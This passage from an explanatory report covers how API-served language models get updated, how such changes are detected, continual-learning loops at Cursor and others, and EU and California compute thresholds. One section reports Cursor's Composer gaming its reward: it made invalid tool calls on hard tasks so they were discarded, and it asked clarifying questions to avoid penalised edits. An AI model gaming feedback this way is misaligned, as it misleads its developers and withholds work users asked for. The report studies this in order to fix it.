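Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the provider had altered how it converts tokens to text. The method can't distinguish such changes from new weights. It also works only where providers return log-probabilities, which was 23% of the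 endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. A provider could also recognise the test and answer it from a stored copy, or refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

Some of the same researchers then found a way to do without log-probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's first choice. Suppose the model scores token A higher than token B by a gap g. If those are the only candidates, the chance of getting A is

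1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. With a perfect tie, g is 0 and the chance is 50%. If an update then moves g to 0.01, the chance at a temperature of 1 is 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it is 99.995%. A tiny change to the weights turns a coin toss into a near certainty.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and hardware noise produce many. The study found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. The test samples each border input 50 times, then samples it again later to check whether the same tokens still appear.

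The test raises false alarms far more often than it misses changes. With two tied tokens and three new samples, all three samples will match by chance a quarter of the time, which produces a false alarm. If one of the tokens has dropped out, the test misses it only if that token also failed to appear in the 50 original samples, which almost never happens. Ten new samples would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. Combining five border inputs with three samples each gave an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that uses only output tokens scored 0.61 at the same cost. The new test still scored 0.87 on models after a single step of fine-tuning.

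In live use, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which Together AI's changelog confirms as the Mistral redirect. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that silent changes became more common. The later study also covered only cheap endpoints, so its results don't apply to the most expensive models.

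Log-probabilities and border inputs concern only the first token, so they could miss a change that makes answers shorter without changing how they begin. *You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of longer text collected at two dates, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This method can also detect subtle prompt injections, where someone slips extra instructions into a model's input, and cases where a provider mixes text from several models. It needs much more text, though, and *You've Changed* suggests that volunteers could share the cost by running public observatories.

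These tests detect changes well, but they give little indication of how much a change matters. A method that can detect one training step on one example would just as surely detect the April GPT-4o update or a trillion tokens of continued pretraining. A positive result is a reason to investigate, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether an update used more than a third of the original training compute.

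### Can anyone trace the compute?

To work out cumulative compute after several updates, someone needs a record for each snapshot. It follows a simple rule:

cumulative compute = parent's cumulative compute + compute added since

Four kinds of information would be enough to apply it:

- The parent. This is the exact checkpoint from which further training started, or several checkpoints if the developer merged weights.
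- Tokens. The record needs the number of training tokens at each stage, with the active parameters and sequence lengths.
- Reinforcement-learning compute. Developers would have to measure this from chip time and list generating attempts separately from updating the weights, because European rules may not always count both.
- Dates. The record should show when the provider began serving the snapshot, under which names, and when it stopped.

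An updated model's total training compute depends on which model the update was trained from, a detail that is easy to overlook. Suppose GPT-4o's pretraining took 100 units of compute and each round of post-training takes 5, so the first release has a total of 105. If OpenAI starts every update from the same pretrained base, the fifth update also has a total of 105. If it trains each update from the one before, the fifth has a total of 130, almost a quarter more. OpenAI's description, in which post-training begins from a pretrained base model, suggests that every update starts from the same base, but it doesn't rule out training each from the one before. For a developer that updates a model automatically every few days, the two totals would soon be very far apart.

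Developers of closed models publish little about how they train updates. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it trained the model on public, private and synthetic data with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and that its test results come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. This at least ties the tests to particular weights, but the card's account of training gives no token count, compute figure or parent model. OpenAI explained the rewards for its April update more fully than developers usually do, but gave no compute figure. Developers of fully open models, such as the K2 Team and the Allen Institute, publish enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of the training record.

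The EU's training summaries give some of the missing information, such as the release date and any parent model that was already on the EU market. They must also disclose whether the provider trained on data from users' interactions with its products, which would include the thumbs-up ratings. They don't have to report compute, and the top band for text covers anything above 10 trillion tokens, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio.

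Providers don't have to revise their summaries often enough to record every snapshot. They must date each revision, but the European Commission lets them wait up to six months unless the new data makes a material difference. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one six-monthly revision could cover two or three versions. An update that changed only the weighting of existing rewards might not need a revision, and a version that OpenAI withdrew after four days could fall entirely between two revisions.

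Publishing only the dates of updates would help, and would reveal nothing about a developer's methods. Outsiders could run detection tests continuously and compare the changes they find with the provider's list. If they found a change that wasn't on it, the provider would have to explain whether it had altered the infrastructure or omitted a snapshot.

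## How do models keep training after deployment?

OpenAI updated GPT-4o every couple of months and treated each update as a separate project. A few developers now run a loop, using customers' reactions to one version to train the next, sometimes within hours. Cursor, which makes Composer, has described its loops in the most detail, including how they went wrong.

Developers have good reason to keep updating their models. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* cites a study in which 91% of 128 pairings of models and data sets got worse over time. That figure is for machine learning in general, but a language model's knowledge also goes out of date.

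### Four things called continual learning

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, for example, that a chatbot's weights don't change when a user praises its answer. "Continual learning" can refer to four ways for a model to keep learning despite this, only some of which use training compute.

A developer can train new weights and deploy them to all users. This is the kind of continued training that could turn one model into another, and it uses compute as any other training does.

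A developer can also leave the shared weights unchanged and train a small additional set for each user or company. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, places two thin matrices beside each large one. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8, or about 66,000 (0.4% as many). Training the adapter still takes about two-thirds as much computation as training all the weights, because every token passes through the whole network in both directions. The developer skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights, which is about two of the usual six operations per parameter per token. Cognitum One (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents, says its on-device engine adapts to each customer with a method called MicroLoRA, but its press release gives no results.

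Other methods change the weights during a single task, such as by taking a few training steps on a document the user has supplied, and then usually discard the change. If a model with 27 billion parameters takes 100 steps on 4,000 tokens each, the formula 6 × P × D gives 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP. Ten million such tasks would use a substantial 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, but each copy of the model would receive only the 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP from its own task.

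Finally, a product can store notes about past work and show them to the model later. This uses no training compute because the weights stay the same, but the product may behave quite differently. Geeky Gadgets' *Can We Teach AI to Learn from Mistakes Without Forgetting* counts such memory as an early level of continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, uses the term only when deployment changes the weights. He also sets out the case for leaving the weights alone, which is that a long enough context window might hold the six months of experience an employee might need to become useful.

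### Training Cursor Tab on accepted suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Each displayed suggestion produces a clear signal, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

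Cursor wanted the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. Jain gives a simplified reward rule that has this effect: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours suggestions above that level and silence below it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

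To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

∇J = average of R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a (a particular suggestion, or none) in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to move the weights. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, in proportion to the reward.

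Cursor releases versions so often because the average has to be over actions taken by the current model. If the old model offered a certain kind of suggestion 90% of the time and the new one offers it 10% of the time, data from the old model would mostly concern behaviour that training has already made rare. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can compute the next step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day, each based on roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

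The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the benefit came from removing suggestions that users would have rejected. With an old acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. This is an improvement for users, but it is stronger evidence that the model learned when not to make a suggestion than that its predictions got better.

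Users also can't give feedback on suggestions the model never shows, so if their preferences change, training may not reflect the change. Policy gradient methods need some randomness in the model's choices partly for this reason.

### The five-hour loop for Composer

Composer writes and edits code over many steps, so its feedback is harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. Cursor normally trains it with reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments, where it is much easier to imitate a computer than the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described training on real users as well. Each cycle takes about five hours:

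1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model, and its software records how they respond.
2. It gathers billions of tokens from these interactions.
3. Its data pipeline converts the responses into rewards, based partly on the edits the model makes.
4. The training system calculates changes to all the weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
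6. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

In Snowflake's terms, this is both continuous training, because each run produces a separate version that Cursor can test and record before release, and continual learning, because Cursor keeps training the same weights on new data. Even a very fast loop leaves a series of identifiable checkpoints, which helps anyone who wants to trace an updated model.

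For Composer 1.5, Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users took part, how long the test lasted, how many updates separated the versions or how uncertain the figures are. They also don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

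GitHub's *The road to better completions* also reports gains from a new custom model for its Copilot assistant, with a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters. These numbers aren't comparable with Cursor's because the starting points differ, but they suggest that a developer can improve a coding product without replacing its weights every few hours.

### When the model games the feedback

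Training on rewards can also strengthen behaviour that the developer didn't intend. In Cursor's loop, this can happen at any step between the user's screen and the reward calculation.

Cursor originally discarded interactions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. Attempting it has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so making an invalid call is better, because a discarded interaction has no effect on training, as if its reward were 0. When Cursor counted invalid calls as failures, their reward fell to −1, and attempting the task became the better choice again.

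Composer later began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, so Cursor couldn't simply penalize them all. But without a change, the incentive would have sharply reduced the number of edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both faults follow the same pattern as Tab's reward rule, which gives zero for doing nothing. The rule is meant to let Tab stay silent, which is often right, but it would also let an agent avoid a job that people have asked it to do.

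Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating than simulations do, since people who need working code will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was also trained on a reward that came partly from users, and it got good reactions from users in trials. Cursor's signals are probably more reliable than a thumbs-up, because whether code survives in a project depends on more than a first impression. But code with a hidden security flaw can survive for years, and a reward based on persistence would count it as a success.

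Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works on longer tasks in the background may get it only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. It would also be harder to fit into a five-hour cycle.

### What other companies say

xAI, now SpaceXAI, made a bigger claim about a general chatbot. It opened the public beta of Grok 4.20 on 17 February 2026 with what The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) calls a "rapid learning" architecture, meaning that the model would keep improving while the public used it. The weekly schedule appears in Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), on a shop's blog, which quotes Elon Musk, the company's head, as saying that "major upgrades are still landing every week".

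It is unclear whether those upgrades were new weights, a new system prompt or new software around the model. The company didn't fully disclose the details, according to The News International. Beta 2 followed on 3 March, two weeks after the first beta. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists improvements in following instructions, reducing false claims, displaying mathematical notation, deciding when to search for images, and showing several images at once. New weights could account for all of these, but the company might have made some of them in the surrounding software.

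Businesses that used Grok 4.20 through xAI's developer platform or Google Cloud seem to have had fixed versions. xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) has one entry for the model's launch in March and lists no weekly updates. In June, Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded model names containing "0309", which looks like the date 9 March. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page lists a single version of the reasoning model, released on 14 April. None of these records covers the Grok app, so they don't refute the claim of weekly updates, but no independent source confirms it.

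Musk made a stronger promise about the next model. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* (2026), he said in April that improvements would arrive almost every day and that xAI would publish release notes for them. By the summer xAI was also releasing new named models quickly, with Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. xAI's claims are the hardest to check, but by then it had bought Cursor, which has the best-documented training loop. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that xAI said it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor.

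Other firms sell the method as a service. In January, Datawizz (2026) launched a product that turns customers' production data into training material. In a support department, for example, an employee's correction to a suggested reply becomes a preference signal, and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. Customers decide how often to train, and they can choose to train less than continuously to control spending. Datawizz's announcement gives no measured results.

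There is also little outside evidence for Cursor's loops. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from a separate reinforcement-learning project, calls Tab the first successful case of improving a live service this way, but it relies on Cursor's account. Composer 2.5 did well on Artificial Analysis's independent coding index, but that result is for a named release and can't show how much training on users contributed.

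### Noise, drift and forgetting

User feedback is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that their training needs large batches to make progress. Testing an update takes a lot of data as well. Suppose users accept 30% of suggestions and an update raises that by 0.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, a company needs about

16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 3.4 million

displayed suggestions for each version. Tab can probably collect that many within hours. A product with a thousand users would need years, so it would have to update less often or accept changes that it couldn't verify.

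Frequent updates can also hide a slow decline. Cursor tests each checkpoint for significant regressions, apparently against the one before. If every update lowered some general skill by 0.01 points, no practical test would detect the change from a single update, but a year of updates every five hours, about 1,750 in total, would lower the skill by more than 17 points. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

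The underlying cause is forgetting, also the main danger in continued pretraining. Researchers first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it remains a problem in large language models. Opinions differ on how soon that will change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The results published by November 2026 were encouraging but much narrower than that.

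The clearest industrial test is *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), which used five years of data from Bosch to predict when machines would need maintenance. The models had to learn 25 product configurations as they arrived while still handling the older ones, and Bosch couldn't keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence that methods designed to limit forgetting can be worth using, though a chatbot has far more skills that further training could damage.

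A team at Georgia Tech tested whether further training could teach language models about new events. The team invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including a World Cup won by Brazil, because a model might already have seen real news. Its method, Synapse, has another language model write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events, then trains the target model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 then answered 73.67% of questions correctly, against 63.32% with one of the best rival methods. For Gemma 3 the figures were 79.07% and 53.73%. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database still worked better. The team hasn't tested Synapse on a continuing stream of real news, where forgetting would have more time to build up over repeated updates.

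Researchers have tested repeated updates on recommender systems, which predict what a user will want next. In *WeightRec*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect a recommender and write small programs that edit its weights. They kept an edit only if it worked on more recent data than the data used to design it, which guards against fitting outdated habits. After three updates, the recommendations scored on average 25% higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning on a measure of how near the top of the list the right items appear. Three updates is a short sequence for a system that might need one every day.

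### Changing weights without training

Editing a model's weights directly raises the question of whether that counts as training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters receives its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems, looks for the cause of its mistakes, and changes the weights responsible. It uses no gradients, only forward passes, the same calculations used to serve users. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

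The accuracy gains Liu describes over eight sessions didn't build on each other, because every session started from the original weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five, and one of the three gains was too small to be statistically significant. Liu describes accuracy as only rising, but it will seldom fall if a system keeps its old weights whenever a new edit fails its tests. The three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

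Direct edits can nevertheless have large effects. The Rio Times also describes work at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The gradient-training compute for both experiments would be zero. Counting the forward passes used to find an edit seems more sensible, since those passes produced the new weights, though the total would still be tiny relative to the change in behaviour.

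### How much compute does one update use?

No developer in these examples publishes the compute of a production update, but Cursor gives enough for a rough estimate. Its phrase "billions of tokens" sets the scale for a Composer cycle. The size of Composer 1.5 is not public, so the estimate borrows the 32 billion active parameters of Composer 2. Training on one billion tokens would then take

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

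Training on one billion tokens would take about 180 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed, or one hour on 180 chips. Ten billion tokens would take ten times as much. This estimate could be too low, because coding sessions are long and attention takes more compute per token in long sequences, or too high, because Cursor may train on only part of the data it collects.

| Update | Published figures | Compute per update |
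|---|---|---|
| Composer, every five hours | Billions of tokens | About 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per billion tokens, if the model is the size of Composer 2 |
| Cursor Tab, every 1.5 to 2 hours | Over 400 million requests a day | No estimate possible without the model's size and token counts |
| Grok 4.20, weekly by the company's account | None | No estimate possible |
| Liu's self-editing model, per session | One graphics chip for a few hours | At most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming an H100 at full speed for five hours |

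One billion tokens is about 1/30,000 of the roughly 30 trillion used to train Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2. A single update is therefore far too small to matter for any compute threshold, though it may change how thousands of people write software the same day.

The estimate also leaves out the compute used to generate the interactions. In Cursor's loop, the model produces training data while responding to customers' requests, so the developer doesn't have to generate that data separately. Counting this compute would add a third to the total for each update.

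## What happens when a deployed model's cumulative compute crosses a legal threshold?

A single update after release uses very little compute, but a provider that updates a model every week may eventually push the model's total past a legal threshold. The European Commission holds that the provider must then notify it and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, even if customers have been using the model for months. A phrase in the preamble to the EU AI Act suggests otherwise, and no court has ruled on the question.

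### The duty to keep counting

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pretraining run starts, since by then the provider has planned the run and set aside the chips. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training begins.

If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must "closely monitor" the model's actual and expected compute throughout its lifecycle, including after release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it.

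The additional duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, start when the model meets the threshold, not when the Commission replies to the provider's notification. The Commission has not announced a grace period for models that customers already use, so a provider that expects its model to cross the threshold should prepare beforehand. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the provider.

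Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 may be an exception. Their August 2027 deadline covers the whole lifecycle, which seems to include crossing the threshold in 2026. The Commission doesn't discuss this case.

### Does compute used after release count?

The difficulty comes from recital 111 in the Act's preamble. It says that cumulative compute includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

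On a narrow reading, the compute count stops at release. This is the more natural meaning of "prior to deployment", and it fits the next recital, which assumes that providers can tell from their planning, before training ends, whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission's lifecycle rule also gives this reading some support. If every update belongs to the same model, then that model has been deployed since its first release, and any later training comes after deployment.

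On a broad reading, the count continues for as long as the provider trains the model. Article 51, which sets the threshold, refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training and gives no cut-off date. The recital lists what the total "includes", so the list need not be complete. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't override an article. "Deployment" could also mean the deployment of each version, because a provider always trains an update before serving it.

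The Commission takes the broad reading. In its guidelines, it quotes the recital, then tells providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities. It doesn't explain why this instruction omits the recital's phrase "prior to deployment".

The broad reading is probably the better one, mainly because the narrow reading would be easy to exploit. A provider could release a model just below the threshold and do the rest of its training the following week. The Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use, but it would have to identify the model first. A provider facing a fine would have a respectable argument for the narrow reading, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

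### A worked crossing

Suppose a provider releases a model that took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then updates it every week using 5 × 10^22 FLOP each time. On the broad reading, the time until it reaches the threshold is

(10^25 − 9.0 × 10^24) ÷ (5 × 10^22) = 20 weeks

The provider would have to notify the Commission by week 22 at the latest. If it had decided at release to continue the weekly updates, it could foresee the crossing, so the two weeks would run from that decision.

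The crossing date is very uncertain because the Commission allows an error of 30% in compute estimates. The true figure at release could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. At the high end, the model was already over the threshold at release. At the low end, it has 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to go, which takes 74 weeks if the provider's weekly figure is exact. If the true compute of both the original run and the updates is 30% below the estimates, the crossing is 106 weeks away.

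The Commission accepts a provider's best estimate, so in practice week 20 is the date to plan for. To be sure its model was below the threshold, a provider would need an estimate under about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Open-ended updates also make it hard to say when a provider "knows" that it will cross. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that providers notify when they commit resources to pretraining, and ask for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty. A company that intends to update a model indefinitely is certain to cross eventually, so the rule, taken literally, would make it notify at once, even if the crossing were ten years away. The Commission's phrase "reasonably likely" suggests a nearer horizon, but the Commission doesn't specify one.

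### Has this happened?

There is no publicly known case of a model passing 10^25 FLOP through training after release, and no published notification of one.

Beyond its guidelines, the European Commission has said little about this question. In its FAQ on enforcement, it says that providers must notify it when they know they are "developing one of the most advanced models", and that its AI Office has received information from providers and held compliance talks with them since August 2025. The FAQ doesn't mention models that cross the threshold after release. The AI Office's first formal requests for information covered monitoring models after release, but Mondaq describes this as monitoring how people use them, and the Commission has not named the recipients.

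The European Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 52* page. A model that crosses the threshold after release should eventually be added, although the Act doesn't require the list to show when or how a model qualified.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a crossing independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking reported training compute. Erben and colleagues consider monitoring large computing clusters, but this would probably miss the updates in the example, because 5 × 10^22 FLOP a week takes only about 280 Nvidia H100 chips running at 30% of peak speed. That is a tiny number for companies that train such models.

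### The same model in California

California's threshold is ten times higher, so the example model would need 1,820 weeks, or 35 years, to reach it. A model with ten times the compute at release (9.0 × 10^25 operations) and ten times the weekly increase (5 × 10^23) would reach it in 20 weeks.

The dispute over recital 111 doesn't arise under California's law, because the definitions on CounselStack don't limit the compute count to work done before release. They refer to "other material modifications", so a developer could argue that trivial fine-tuning doesn't count, but that argument would be hard to make for a year of weekly updates.

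The law's duties could reach the developer of the larger model at two points:

- Becoming a frontier developer. A company that planned from the start to continue past 10^26 arguably qualifies before it crosses, because the definition includes anyone who "intends to use" enough compute. A company without such a plan qualifies when it crosses.
- Publishing a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model.

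Whether a report is due is the harder question. The update in week 20 adds about half a per cent to the model's total compute, and few people would call that a substantial modification. But the company had no frontier model before that week, so the version that crosses the threshold is probably a "new frontier model". The report would then be due by the day customers get that version, because California allows no two-week period afterwards. A developer could reply that a model its customers have used for five months is not new, and the statute doesn't specify what happens when an existing model comes to meet the definition.

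In practice this may rarely matter, because a company that can train at this scale has probably already trained another frontier model. Crossing the threshold would then add little to its obligations beyond a report on one more model.

### Does serving customers add to the count?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares compute thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and finds that none of them counts the compute used to run a model, as opposed to training it. A model therefore gets no closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold by answering more questions.

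The answer is less clear when the provider trains on chatbot conversations. These conversations are partly machine-generated text that the provider keeps private, so the Commission's rule on private synthetic data could cover the compute used to generate that text.

The answer greatly affects the example. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, and the table assumes the model generated every token in its weekly training data.

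| What counts | FLOP per week | Weeks until crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 5.0 × 10^22 | 20 |
| Training, and generating the answers the provider trains on | 6.7 × 10^22 | 15 |
| Training, and generating all answers, if the provider trains on one in ten | 2.2 × 10^23 | 4.6 |
| Training, and generating all answers, if the provider trains on one in a hundred | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 |

The last two rows treat unused conversations as discarded samples, which seems wrong. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The Commission counts all 100 because the developer needed them all to get those 10. A provider that trains on one conversation in a hundred didn't need the other 99 to get that one, and generated them because customers asked for them.

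It is less clear whether to count the compute used to generate answers that the provider does train on. The Commission's general rule depends on whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities, and this compute did. The test in Recital 111 is whether the activity was intended to improve the model, and the provider mainly intended to serve a customer. The Commission doesn't address this case. A cautious provider would count this compute, which in the example means the model crosses the threshold five weeks earlier. If the provider generates several answers to one question and shows the customer only the best, the extra ones look much more like ordinary synthetic data.

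*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives a different reason why regulators should consider the compute used to run models. A developer can often get the same ability from a model with about a hundredth of the training compute if the model does a hundred to a thousand times more computation per answer. Under the current rules, weekly adjustments to a model's tone count toward the threshold, but making the model reason for much longer does not.

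### A count that never resets

The main objection to the Commission's approach is that cumulative compute only grows, so continued updates will eventually push a model past any fixed threshold, though smaller updates take longer.

How soon a model crosses the threshold depends on the size of its updates. Suppose a provider updated a model every five hours, in a loop like Cursor's, and the model started with Kimi K2.5's estimated total compute of 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP. At one billion tokens per update, the model would cross the threshold after about 13 years, when probably nobody would still be using it. At ten billion tokens per update, it would take about 15 months.

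The more serious complaint is that cumulative compute can grow without the model getting much better, because updates partly replace one another. A model that learns this month's news may forget last month's, but the compute for both still counts toward the total.

Even if nothing is lost, a small addition doesn't do much. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law from pretraining, under which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliably detectable improvement, which requires 14.4% more compute. The example model crosses after adding 11.1%, which would lower its error by about 1.6%:

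1 − 1.111^(−0.15) ≈ 0.016

By that measure, the model's legal status changes before anyone could be sure that the model itself has changed. The formula describes pretraining, so it is of little use for reinforcement learning, where a small amount of compute can have a large effect.

The objection applies to any threshold, since a model trained in one run with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^25. The small updates also add up, and after 180 weeks the example provider has doubled the original compute. If it had done that in a single run, nobody would object to counting it, and a rule that ignored small updates would encourage providers to split up large ones. A regulator learns very little from the date of the crossing, but that isn't a reason to leave the updates out.

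### Alternatives to the running total

Several rules would treat the example model differently.

| Rule | When the example model crosses |
|---|---|
| The Commission's running total | After 20 weeks |
| Updates count only once they exceed 15% of the original compute | After 27 weeks |
| Each update counts for one year | After 20 weeks |
| The count returns to the original figure at each release | Never |
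| The threshold rises by 20% a year | Never |
| The threshold is 10^26 FLOP | After about 35 years |
| A capability test | Depends on the results |

Pistillo and Villalobos propose the 15% rule, rounded up from their figure of 14.4%. They designed it for a US executive order that the government has since revoked, and suggest adapting the EU's notification procedure to match. They would add up separate rounds of fine-tuning, so a provider couldn't avoid the rule by splitting its work. Routine adjustments usually take less than 1% of the original compute, so they wouldn't trigger the rule on their own. But a provider that keeps updating will eventually pass 15%, so the rule only postpones the problem.

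Counting only the updates made within a recent time window would keep the example model below the threshold only if the window were 20 weeks or less. A one-year window would let up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of updates accumulate, more than the 10^24 FLOP that separates the model from the threshold. Applying a one-year window to the original pretraining as well would be worse, because the model would leave the systemic-risk class a year after pretraining with its abilities intact.

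Counting compute separately for each release has the opposite weakness. If each weekly release is counted from 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, none exceeds 9.05 × 10^24, even after a hundred releases have together added 5 × 10^24. If each release's count instead includes the compute of all earlier releases, it equals the running total.

A capability test comes closest to what the law is meant to catch, and Recital 111 expects the Commission to supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks. But a provider can't run a full set of tests for every weekly update, and Erben and colleagues prefer compute as a first filter partly because providers can estimate it before training. The compute total could determine when a provider has to test, and the test results could determine whether the extra duties apply. The Commission doesn't seem close to adopting this approach. An internal note set aside the systemic-risk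 criteria for 2026 but kept a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Regularly raising the threshold could keep a model that accumulates compute slowly from crossing it. The example model gains 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP every year, while a threshold that rises by a fixed percentage gains more each time. If the threshold rose 20% a year, it would always stay just above the model's cumulative compute. Frontier training compute has grown much faster than 20% a year, doubling about every six months according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

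A rising threshold also fits Erben and colleagues' view that the threshold is meant to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A model that takes until years after its release to pass 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be one of them. But a rising threshold would also stop covering older models whose abilities are as dangerous as before, unless the danger depends on being ahead of other models.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according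 to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### Contesting the classification

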